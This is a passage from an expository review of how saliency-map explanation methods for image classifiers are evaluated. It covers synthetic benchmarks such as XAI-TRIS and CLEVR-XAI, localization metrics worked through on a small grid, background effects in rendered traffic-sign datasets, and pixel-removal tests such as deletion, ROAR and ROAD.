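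*x*₁ = *s* + *d*

*x*₂ = *d*

The label depends only on *s*, and the glare *d* varies independently of it, so pixel 2, which records only the glare, is useless by itself for predicting the label. But the best model computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, which removes the glare and leaves *s*. If *s* is 5 and *d* is 3, the pixels are 8 and 3, and the model outputs 5. Statisticians call a variable like pixel 2 a suppressor. The model's weights are 1 and −1, so the gradient gives both pixels the same importance apart from the sign.

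In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) treat this as a mistake. They hold that an explanation should mark a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label, because people tend to assume that a highlighted region has one. Someone who sees the wall highlighted might conclude that the network has confused the wall with the sign.

But the output does depend on pixel 2. If a reflection raises that pixel from 3 to 6 and leaves pixel 1 unchanged, the output falls from 5 to 2. A faithful map has to show this dependence, and a safety assessor would want to know about it. A method that ignores suppressors shows which pixels carry information about the label, but it can miss pixels that could disturb the network.

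The XAI-TRIS benchmark contains 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels for each version of its four tasks. In each task, a network has to distinguish two classes by T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris blocks.

| Task | How the two classes differ |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, multiplied into the background |
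| Moving shapes | A T or an L at a random position and rotation |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, either both positive or both negative in one class, and one of each in the other |

The background is random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighboring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape carries information about the noise inside it, and a network can use that pixel as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and kept the tasks on which average accuracy reached 80%. They then compared sixteen explanation methods with four maps that ignore the network: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself.

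The popular methods often failed to do significantly better than these four. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the popular methods on the moving shapes and on XOR. Most methods also did worse on smoothed noise than on plain noise, as one would expect if they were marking suppressors. Networks with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different maps.

The edge detector's better score is weaker evidence against the explanation methods than it seems. To get the networks to solve the moving-shapes task, Clark and colleagues had to make the shapes stand out strongly from the background, which also makes them easy for an edge detector to find. They themselves advise caution in interpreting these results. The methods also lost points for highlighting suppressors, but the network may actually depend on those suppressors.

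Gjølbye and colleagues tried to remove suppressors from the maps. Their method, PatternLocal, scores a pixel by how strongly it varies together with the output of a simplified local model. In the sign example, pixel 2 scores zero because it varies independently of the output, *s*. PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on XOR and on moving shapes, but with moving shapes on smoothed noise it did about as well as the edge detectors or worse. The edge detectors failed on example brain scans whose artificial lesions lack sharp edges. PatternLocal needs similar training images in which the same things appear in roughly the same places, which is common in medical scans but not in street scenes.

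*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that brings several of these benchmarks together, so that developers can submit new methods for automatic scoring. The platform is also meant to include images of 8 × 8 pixels in which the designers control the suppressor exactly. Two blobs on the left carry the label, and two blobs along the top carry only noise. A label blob and a noise blob overlap in the top left corner, so a network can use the other noise blob to remove noise from the overlap.

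### Rendered objects and shapes on crowded backgrounds

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses more realistic pictures. Each of its 10,000 computer-rendered images shows 3 to 10 colored objects on a gray surface, and the network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because the question determines which object matters, the same image needs different maps for different questions, and a method that highlights every object will do badly.

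The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that can involve counting and comparing. Complex questions allow more than one reasonable definition of the relevant objects, so the benchmark includes three versions of the answer. For example, if the question asks how many objects are the same size as the brown sphere, the narrowest version marks only the sphere, while a broader one also marks the objects to count.

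The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues measured what share of each map's total importance fell on the object the question was about. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) put 85% there, integrated gradients 71%, SmoothGrad 60% and the plain gradient 49%. Grad-CAM and Deconvnet, an early variant of the gradient, were by far the worst.

These figures depend heavily on settings. Arras and colleagues used the benchmark itself to choose the best settings for each method, which nobody can do for an ordinary network. Integrated gradients scored 71% with a reference image in the average color of the training images, but only 27% with a black one. Most of each image is gray background, so the average is probably close to that gray, and the formula then gives the background a low score whatever the network does. The black reference that suited the hand-written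 network of Brandt and colleagues therefore failed here, partly because of the background color. LRP was just as sensitive to settings, and one of its standard rules did very poorly when applied to every layer. Samek, who helped develop LRP, told BIFOLD that the team was extremely happy with how well LRP did.

Arras and colleagues also checked whether the network relies on the target object. It can learn an object's color only from the object itself, so the correct explanation is fairly certain for color questions. When they scored the methods on these questions alone, the results for the best three rose by no more than 2 percentage points. They conclude that the network focuses on the target object for the other questions too. That is plausible, but it uses saliency maps to confirm the standard for judging them. To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network may also have to process other objects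 to rule them out, so some of the importance that LRP placed on those objects could be correct.

XAI-Units also has an image test, which uses trained networks instead of handwritten ones. Lee and colleagues placed geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, with every combination equally common. Integrated gradients put 95% of the importance inside the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% for a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer combines distant patches more freely. If so, its maps may be right and the assumption that it uses only the shape may be wrong. Integrated gradients could also work less well on transformers, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

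Domeniconi and colleagues designed their 2026 dataset to make the assumption safer. Its images show filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in color, size, rotation and position, and some are very small, which is useful for judging methods meant to find distant pedestrians. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, and the test images use backgrounds the networks did not see in training. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. Domeniconi and colleagues infer from this that the networks use the shapes, and they call it "definitely an error" for a map to include the background.

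That seems too strong. An empty square differs from a filled one because the background is visible inside it, so those background pixels help identify the class. Pixels just outside the shape can help a network separate its edge from the clutter. The design does prevent a network from using a particular scene as a shortcut to the class, which is the most common worry with real photographs.

### Why accuracy does not settle the question

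A network with high accuracy has found some solution, but several solutions may fit the same images equally well. In the simplest example, the linear task in XAI-TRIS, every image has either a T at the top left or an L at the bottom right. A network can always be right by using only the top left, answering "T" if there is a T there and "L" otherwise. Clark and colleagues therefore count both places as correct and use a score that does not penalize a map for leaving one out. This is fair to the methods, but a map can then get a full score for highlighting an L that the network never used.

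A dataset of toy trains shows how easily a designer can miss an alternative solution. *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020) describes 500,000 small generated pictures of trains over fragments of photographs, with 39 yes-or-no attributes, boxes around wagons, wheels and other parts, and the logical rules behind the labels. One rule defines a train as long if it has at least two long wagons or at least three wagons of any kind.

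Long wagons are 34 pixels long and short ones 24. A train that does not count as long has at most two wagons, only one of which can be long, so its wagons total at most 58 pixels. The wagons of a long train total at least 68 pixels, the length of two long wagons. A network can therefore label every train correctly either by counting wagons, as in the published rule, or by adding up their lengths. A faithful map would look different in the two cases, and although the rule explains the label, researchers cannot use it to determine which map is correct.

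### A yellow note on stop signs

Another approach is to plant a shortcut and check whether the network has learned it. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) used photographs of American traffic signs from the LISA dataset, sorted into five classes. They added a yellow square resembling a sticky note to 100%, 50% or 20% of the stop signs in the training images. They then trained ProtoPNet, a network that classifies images by comparing parts of them with learned examples.

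When every stop sign in training had a note, the network recognized 100% of the test stop signs with a note but only 6.5% of those without one. This is strong evidence, independent of any saliency map, that the network relied on the note. When only half of the training signs had a note, the network had to learn to recognize signs without one too, and it recognized 94.6% of them.

The version with 50% is closer to real shortcuts, but nobody knows how much of the importance should fall on the note when the network can also recognize the sign without it. The network still did slightly better on signs with a note (100%). The maps that Gautam and colleagues made with a variant of LRP concentrated on the note, while ProtoPNet's built-in maps were coarser and highlighted the area around it. A score that only measures how much of the map covers the note would treat the two training sets alike, even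 though the resulting networks behave very differently.

A map may also highlight the note just because it is bright and has sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped to tell them apart. In another, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. The networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. They ranked a random dog as more doglike than a random cat 92% of the time, but only 79% of the time when the watermark no longer gave any information.

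Five explanation methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark in all three cases. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly their maps marked that area, while what the network had learned about the watermark explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector.

Some of this highlighting may still be faithful. Networks trained without watermarks fell from 90% to 87% when half of the test images had one, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their outputs. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class. Even so, their result undermines the common claim that a method works because it found a planted shortcut. A fair test of the yellow note would also include a network trained on clean signs, and would credit a method only if its maps for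 the two networks differed.

### What failure on an easy case proves

Setting a network's weights by hand avoids the problem of alternative solutions, because there is no training that could find one. Brandt and colleagues argue that this is easier than designing a training set that leaves a network only one way to succeed. However, trained networks may do the same job in a very different way.

In the XAI-Units test with canceling inputs, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-written network but 0.060 on networks trained for the same task, even though the trained networks made some mistakes. When inputs cancel in the hand-written network, a hidden unit switches off completely, so the gradient is zero for both inputs. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, which lets some of the signal through. Kernel SHAP did badly on both,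 with errors of 0.470 and 0.574.

Lee and colleagues accept that results on hand-written networks may not carry over to real ones, but argue that only hand-written networks guarantee a match between the model and the expected explanation. They add that a method should at least do what its designers intended. This argument is stronger when a method fails than when it succeeds, because explaining a weighted sum correctly shows very little, while failing on a network with a few dozen units leaves no reason to trust the method on one with millions.

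This holds only if the case is easy and the right answer is undisputed. Integrated gradients handled the canceling inputs worse in the simple network than in the trained one. In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues admit that a strict artificial benchmark could lead people to reject a method that is good enough for its purpose. The most convincing failures involve inputs that have no effect on the output, because no sensible rule for dividing credit would give them any importance.

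Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted copies of a pattern in positions that the later layers of the hand-written image network ignore, because it averages the gradient over all positions before weighting each channel. A railway vision network might respond to a person between the rails and ignore another on the platform. If its last convolutional layer detects both, Grad-CAM could highlight both, and an assessor could not tell from the map which person the network had responded to.

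## Scoring a map by where it falls

For photographs of real streets, researchers often score a saliency map by how much of it falls inside an annotator's outline of an object, such as a pedestrian. This kind of localization metric requires only the map and the outline, so it takes little compute and is very common in comparisons of explanation methods.

### Five metrics on one grid

Suppose an image has 16 pixels and a traffic sign fills the four in the middle, shown in bold. An explanation method has scored each pixel for the correct class. A negative score means the pixel counts against that class.

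| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **6** | **5** | 8 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **3** | **2** | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | −7 | 0 | 0 |

In the formulas below, *G* is the set of pixels on the sign, and *R*ᵢ is the score of pixel *i*.

In the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object:

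pointing game = hits / (hits + misses)

Here the highest score is the 8 beside the sign, so the map counts as a miss. Zhang and colleagues extended each object by a margin of 15 pixels to avoid penalizing coarse maps. On this small grid, a margin of one pixel would make the map a hit.

Thresholded overlap uses the intersection over union (IoU) familiar from object detection. It keeps the set *B* of pixels that score above some threshold and compares it with the sign:

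IoU = |*B* ∩ *G*| / |*B* ∪ *G*|

With a threshold of half the maximum, *B* contains the pixels with values 8, 6 and 5. Two of these lie on the sign, and *B* and the sign together cover five pixels, so the IoU is 0.40. A threshold of 30% of the maximum gives an IoU of 0.60, and a threshold of 70% gives 0.20.

Arras and colleagues proposed two metrics that need no threshold. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total importance that lies on the object:

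mass accuracy = Σ_G *R*ᵢ / Σ *R*ᵢ

The formula requires scores of zero or more. With the −7 set to zero, the result is 16 / 25 = 0.64. Relevance rank accuracy takes the *K* highest-scoring pixels, where *K* is the number of pixels on the object, and counts how many of them lie on it:

rank accuracy = |top *K* ∩ *G*| / *K*

The top four scores are 8, 6, 5 and 3, and three of them lie on the sign, so the result is 0.75. If the −7 became 7 instead of zero, both metrics would fall to 0.50. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of turning the scores for red, green and blue into one non-negative value, and reported the best result for each explanation method.

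The pixel ratio, which Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2024) used for traffic signs in *Synset Signset Germany*, divides the positive importance on the sign by the positive importance in the whole image:

pixel ratio = Σ_G max(*R*ᵢ, 0) / Σ max(*R*ᵢ, 0)

This is the same as mass accuracy with negative scores set to zero, so it is also 0.64 here. The same map fails the pointing game and scores from 0.20 to 0.75 on the other metrics.

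### Position, size and spread

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, which makes the pointing game easy. Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always points at the center of the image. It scored 69.5% on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, while layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% with one of their networks. On the more crowded photographs of COCO, the baseline scored 27.7%. Cropped images of traffic signs are probably an extreme case of the same problem, since the sign is nearly always in the middle.

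Scores also depend on the size of the object. A map that spreads its importance evenly over the image has a mass accuracy equal to the object's share of the area. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) therefore divide mass accuracy by this share and call the result lift. An even map has a lift of 1, and the map on the grid has a lift of 0.64 / 0.25 = 2.56. In their experiments, Grad-CAM won the pointing game on 89% of everyday photographs but on only 20% of brain scans, where the tumors fill a few percent of the image. Yet its lift was slightly higher on the scans (1.65) than on the photographs (1.53).

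Lift does not help much with very large objects. If a field covers 90% of a satellite image, an even map has a mass accuracy of 0.90, so a perfect map has a lift of only 1.11. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested metrics on three collections of aerial and satellite images and found localization metrics unreliable for classes that cover a large area.

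The peak of a Grad-CAM map can miss a very small object because the map's resolution is too low, so a miss may provide no information about the network. After enlargement, the peak lies at the center of one of the map's cells. An object narrower than a cell can fall between two centers, and then no choice of weights can put the peak on it. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that an object has to cover about four cells to avoid this. In a 7 × 7 grid, four cells are 8% of the image, far more than a distant person on a railway line would fill.

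Different kinds of map also score well on different metrics. Arras and colleagues point out that IoU is higher when a map covers the whole object, although a network may need only part of it. Excitation backprop, the method of Zhang and colleagues, has a contrastive version that subtracts the evidence against a class, which leaves mainly the most distinctive parts of an object. With GoogleNet, this version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC, compared with 79.3% for the ordinary version. But when Zhang and colleagues turned the maps into boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive version got 57.0% of the boxes wrong, compared with 38.7% for the ordinary version.

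### Regions marked by people

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, assembled eight image collections with marked regions so that researchers could score explanation methods on all of them in the same way. The collections range from 361 to 17,654 images, and none of the tasks concerns driving. The marked regions have different origins:

- Annotators marked the regions that explain why a photograph shows a man or a woman, or a natural or an urban scene.
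- Radiologists marked nodules in lung scans. A pixel counts if at least half of the radiologists agreed on it.
- Security inspectors drew boxes around forbidden items in X-ray images of baggage.
- For pets and everyday objects, the outline of the animal or object stands in for a human explanation.

Saliency-Bench measures agreement with these regions, a form of plausibility, using the pointing game and the average IoU after thresholding. It also includes an insertion test, which adds the most important pixels to a blank image and tracks the network's confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared six explanation methods on two convolutional networks and also scored the attention maps of a vision transformer.

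The two agreement scores can produce opposite rankings. When the ResNet-18 network was used to tell men from women, integrated gradients had the highest IoU of the six methods (0.344) but the lowest pointing-game score (21%). Grad-CAM had an IoU of 0.130 and a pointing-game score of 31%. RISE did well on both, with 0.342 and 33%. According to the written analysis, Grad-CAM did better than the other methods on the two medical collections, but it has the lowest IoU on both in the published table.

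### The assumption that a sound model looks at the object

Researchers who use a localization score to measure how good an explanation is assume that the network bases its output on the object. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers for which this was false. Some failed to recognize a cow on a beach, and one labeled an empty hilly landscape "herd of sheep". The landscape contains no sheep to highlight, so a faithful map has to highlight the hills.

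*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) argues that misses in the pointing game may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that a classifier uses the background. An explanation method that always highlighted the object would get a perfect score but would never expose a shortcut.

Raising a localization score also does not necessarily make explanations more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to identify three types of brain tumor. They trained some with an extra objective that rewards a network if its Grad-CAM map moves with the image when the image is flipped or cropped. This raised the pointing-game score from 27% to 36% and mass accuracy from 11% to 18%, so the maps agreed better with the tumors. But three tests that remove or restore parts of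 the image gave no consistent sign that the maps had become better guides to what the networks relied on. Results improved on one test, got worse on another and stayed the same on the third.

### Traffic signs in the right and wrong surroundings

A good test of the assumption needs networks that differ only in how much they could learn from the background. A rendering program can put the same wildlife warning sign in a forest and in a city center under otherwise equal conditions, which is rarely possible with real photographs.

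For *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann and colleagues rendered 105,500 images of 211 German traffic signs. A generative network trained on more than 200 worn signs adds dirt and scratches. The rendering program then places the sign on a pole in front of a panoramic photograph, which also determines the lighting, and simulates camera effects such as lens flare and noise. Because the program sets the sign's position, it can produce an exact mask for every image. A network trained only on these rendered images correctly classified 98.2% of real photographs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, compared with 99.9% for a network trained on the real photographs.

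In that first paper, a higher pixel ratio counted as a better explanation. With Kernel SHAP, the ratio fell from 0.74 for sharp images to 0.63 with moderate motion blur and 0.58 with strong blur. But blur smears the sign past its original edge, so if the mask stays sharp, the ratio can fall even when the network still uses only the sign.

The same group then rendered six new datasets to examine what the ratio means (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*). Each dataset has 82 sign classes, with 500 training and 600 test images per class, for a total of 541,200 images across all six. The datasets combine two kinds of background with three levels of camera variation.

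In the correlated datasets, each sign appears where German traffic rules make it most likely. For example, a wildlife warning stands in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the uncorrelated datasets, the program picks the surroundings at random from the same 70 urban and 70 natural panoramas. The camera either faces the sign directly or views it from varying angles. The sideways angle has a standard deviation of 13.3 degrees at the medium level of variation and 26.6 degrees at the high level.

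Sielemann and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on each dataset: ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Small. They computed pixel ratios with Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM on 16,400 test images, all with correlated backgrounds and a frontal view. For Kernel SHAP, they divided each image into 7 × 7 patches and used 1,000 samples.

| Training backgrounds, camera variation | Kernel SHAP: Small | Kernel SHAP: Tiny | Kernel SHAP: ResNet50 | Grad-CAM: Small | Grad-CAM: Tiny | Grad-CAM: ResNet50 |
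|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, none | 0.6589 | 0.6365 | 0.7418 | 0.5466 | 0.8153 | 0.9185 |
| Correlated, none | 0.6333 | 0.6191 | 0.7312 | 0.5873 | 0.6869 | 0.9042 |
| Uncorrelated, medium | 0.6536 | 0.6364 | 0.7362 | 0.6269 | 0.8162 | 0.9145 |
| Correlated, medium | 0.6326 | 0.6247 | 0.7303 | 0.5881 | 0.7008 | 0.9201 |
| Uncorrelated, high | 0.6437 | 0.6426 | 0.7374 | 0.5609 | 0.8440 | 0.9202 |
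| Correlated, high | 0.6387 | 0.6288 | 0.7405 | 0.5109 | 0.7666 | 0.9164 |

Training on uncorrelated backgrounds usually raised the pixel ratio, as expected if these networks relied less on the surroundings. With Kernel SHAP, the ratio rose in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.0049 to 0.0257; the exception was ResNet50 with high camera variation. With Grad-CAM, it rose in seven of nine, by 0.0038 to 0.1284; the exceptions were ResNet50 with medium variation and ConvNeXt-Small with none. Camera variation had no clear effect.

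The smallest of these differences deserve caution. Sielemann and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of at most ±0.0035 for Kernel SHAP and ±0.0070 for Grad-CAM, but these cover only the variation between images. Each ratio comes from a single trained network, and retraining on the same images from different random starting weights might change it by as much as 0.005.

### Two explanation methods, two verdicts

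The choice of explanation method often mattered more than the background. Kernel SHAP gave ConvNeXt-Small a higher pixel ratio than ConvNeXt-Tiny for all six training sets, and Grad-CAM reversed the order for all six. With Grad-CAM, the gap between the networks reached 0.28, more than twice the largest effect of background correlation. An assessor who wanted the network that relies more on the sign would choose Small using Kernel SHAP and Tiny using Grad-CAM.

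Both methods gave ResNet50 the highest ratios. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that the ratio falls as networks get larger, but this holds only for Grad-CAM, since Kernel SHAP gave the larger ConvNeXt a higher ratio than the smaller one. They also suggest that ResNet50 cannot get much useful information from the background, because its ratios hardly changed between correlated and uncorrelated training.

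Part of the disagreement might come from the formula, because the paper defines the denominator of the pixel ratio in two ways, first as the absolute importance in the whole image and then as the positive importance alone. On the small grid, the first version gives 16 / 32 = 0.50 and the second gives 0.64. Kernel SHAP often produces negative scores, whereas Grad-CAM in its usual form discards them, so the first version would lower only the Kernel SHAP ratios. This could explain why the two methods rank the ConvNeXt networks differently only if one of these networks had many more negative scores than the other.

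### Finding the edge of the sign

A network may also use the background to find the sign's outline. German warning signs are triangular and most prohibition signs are round, so the shape alone rules out many classes. To recognize the shape, a network has to detect the edge between the sign and the background, and some of the pixels that show this edge lie outside the mask.

Sielemann and colleagues tested this by training networks on signs of a single shape, where the outline gives little help in telling signs apart. The Kernel SHAP ratio rose in every case, by 0.027 to 0.080 compared with networks trained on all signs. For ConvNeXt-Small, it rose from 0.583 to 0.657 on triangular signs, from 0.647 to 0.689 on circular ones and from 0.722 to 0.753 on rectangular ones. All the increases exceed 0.0257, the largest effect of background correlation measured with Kernel SHAP for all shapes together.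 On triangular signs alone, the background effect reached 0.035.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed more than the shapes. The networks trained on one shape had only 25 classes to distinguish instead of 82, and fewer than a third as many training images. A fairer comparison would use 25 classes of mixed shapes.

The order of the shapes may have an even simpler cause, which is their area. A triangle covers half of the square that encloses it, a circle covers 79%, and a square sign covers all of it. If the signs are about equally wide, a map that spread its importance evenly would also have its highest ratio on rectangular signs and its lowest on triangular ones. Sielemann and colleagues checked that the order stayed the same with smaller patches, but this does not correct for area. Dividing the ratio by the sign's share of the image, as lift does, would correct for it.

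### When looking at the background helps

All three networks did slightly better on test images with correlated backgrounds when they had been trained on such backgrounds, at every level of camera variation. If a low pixel ratio were a sign of a faulty network, they should have done worse. Sielemann and colleagues trained each network three times and calculated a p-value of 0.0001, so such a consistent advantage would be very unlikely if the training backgrounds made no difference. The 54 pairs of results used for this calculation come from only 27 pairs of training runs, each measured at two stages, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

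The advantage was at most about 0.04 percentage points, or 20 of 49,200 test images. All accuracies were above 99%. When the test backgrounds were random instead, the networks trained on correlated backgrounds usually did worse than the others, but by no more than about 0.08 points.

Real signs tend to stand in typical places, so using the surroundings can be sensible. A muddy sign beside a forest road is more likely to warn of deer than of children. But using the surroundings becomes dangerous if the network relies on the forest even when the sign is clearly visible and shows something else. The pixel ratio measures only how much importance falls on the sign, so it cannot distinguish these cases from each other or from a search for the sign's edge. A low ratio is a reason to test the network in other surroundings, but not yet a reason to reject it.

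The study covers only one task and two explanation methods, and its networks are almost perfect. The last limit is the most serious, because without a badly flawed network the experiment cannot show whether the pixel ratio would have revealed one. The network that learned to rely on a yellow note failed on nearly all stop signs without a note, whereas the networks here lost at most 0.11 percentage points when the backgrounds became random. The experiment does show that networks that work well can have quite different pixel ratios.

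## Scoring a map by removing pixels

The pixel ratio measures where a map assigns importance, but not whether the network depends on those pixels. A more direct test is to remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how far the network's output falls. This test needs no annotator's outline, so a map can also get credit for highlighting background that the network uses.

### Deletion and insertion

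Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the two standard versions of this test. The deletion metric works as follows:

1. Run the network on the full image and record its confidence in the chosen class.
2. Set the next *N* pixels in the map's ranking to a constant value, starting with the most important.
3. Run the network again and record the confidence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until none of the original image is left.
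5. Plot the confidence against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

The insertion metric starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. With a good map, confidence falls quickly in deletion and rises quickly in insertion, so a lower area is better for deletion and a higher area is better for insertion.

If *p*ₖ is the share of pixels removed after step *k* and *f*ₖ is the confidence at that point, then

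area = Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ₋₁) × (*f*ₖ₋₁ + *f*ₖ) / 2

Here is a made-up example with four steps:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good map | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Random map | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The area also depends on the network's initial confidence. If a second network were half as confident at every step, the random map would score 0.27 on it and appear to beat the good map on the first network. Deletion scores are therefore suitable for comparing maps of the same network, but not for comparing networks.

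On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE may have had an advantage because it computes its maps by blanking out parts of the image, much as the deletion test does.

They used a constant value for deletion and a blur for insertion because each fill works poorly in the other test. In an insertion test, the network may misclassify an oval patch of original pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon, and a blurred canvas makes such mistakes less likely. In a deletion test, blurring a small region has little effect because a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

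*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion. It argues that deletion is preferable because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it. Later work adapted the removal idea to particular tasks, with scores such as the Accuracy-Sensitivity Quotient for traffic signs and D-Deletion for object detectors.

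### Images with holes

The main objection to these tests is that an image with holes is unlike anything the network was trained on. The output may fall because the image is strange, even if the removed pixels were unimportant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network could not use it.

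This can affect rankings because some patterns of removal look stranger than others. Wang and Wang attribute part of the fall to the isolated pixels that scattered removal leaves behind. A speckled gradient map could therefore get a good deletion score simply because removing its highest-ranked pixels breaks up the image.

The shape of the removed region can also reveal the object. If a map marks a pedestrian precisely and the test paints those pixels black, a black silhouette of a person remains. The network may still predict "person", and the map then gets a poor score because its precision preserved the outline.

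### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each explanation method, they computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average color, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. The further the new networks' accuracy falls, the better the method's score. Retraining means that the altered test images resemble the images the networks were trained on.

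On three photo datasets, the popular methods of plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. SmoothGrad did not beat it either. Two of its variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. More fundamentally, the maps explain the original network, not the retrained one. The network from the previous sections learned to recognize stop signs by a yellow note, so a faithful map highlights the note. If ROAR removes the note from every image, a new network can learn to recognize the red octagon instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map gets a bad score.

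The artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining has a similar difficulty. Only four of its 16 inputs carry information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, which they consider the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell fairly quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative inputs. They conclude that the test without retraining was misleading. But all 16 inputs share a strong source of noise, and the best linear model uses the uninformative inputs to cancel it, just as the network in the glare example uses the wall beside the sign. The original model therefore does depend on those inputs. ROAR measures which pixels carry information about the label that a new network cannot find elsewhere, and these can differ from the pixels the original network uses.

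### Filling the holes

Retraining also makes it easier for the shape of the holes to reveal the answer, because the new network can learn to use that shape as a cue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side, and the retrained network only has to find the hole.

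To check how much this matters, they trained a network on only the black-and-white pattern of removed and remaining pixels in images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with some explanation methods, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy, called ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes hard to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbors and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones:

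*x* = (1/6) × (sum of direct neighbors) + (1/12) × (sum of diagonal neighbors)

If the four direct neighbors have values of 60, 60, 90 and 90, and the four diagonal neighbors have the same values, the missing pixel becomes 300/6 + 300/12 = 75. When neighboring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves their equations together. It adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognize the filled pixels by their smoothness.

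Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a constant fill, the correlation between the two rankings of the methods was about zero. With ROAD's fill, it rose to 0.58 without retraining and 0.61 with retraining. Retraining then made little difference to the ranking, so ROAD skips it. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

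Consistent rankings can still be wrong. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred saliency maps before testing them. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. They conclude that both tests favor blurry maps, whether or not these are more informative.

This does not fully follow, because blurring can make a noisy map more accurate by averaging out the noise. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. It used ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species, with two kinds of removal that depend on neither the network nor the image. Accuracy was 71% when half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28% when one randomly placed rectangle covering half of the image was removed. A single large hole can hide a whole bird, while scattered holes leave some of every part visible.

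This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well in ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

### Training a network to accept missing patches

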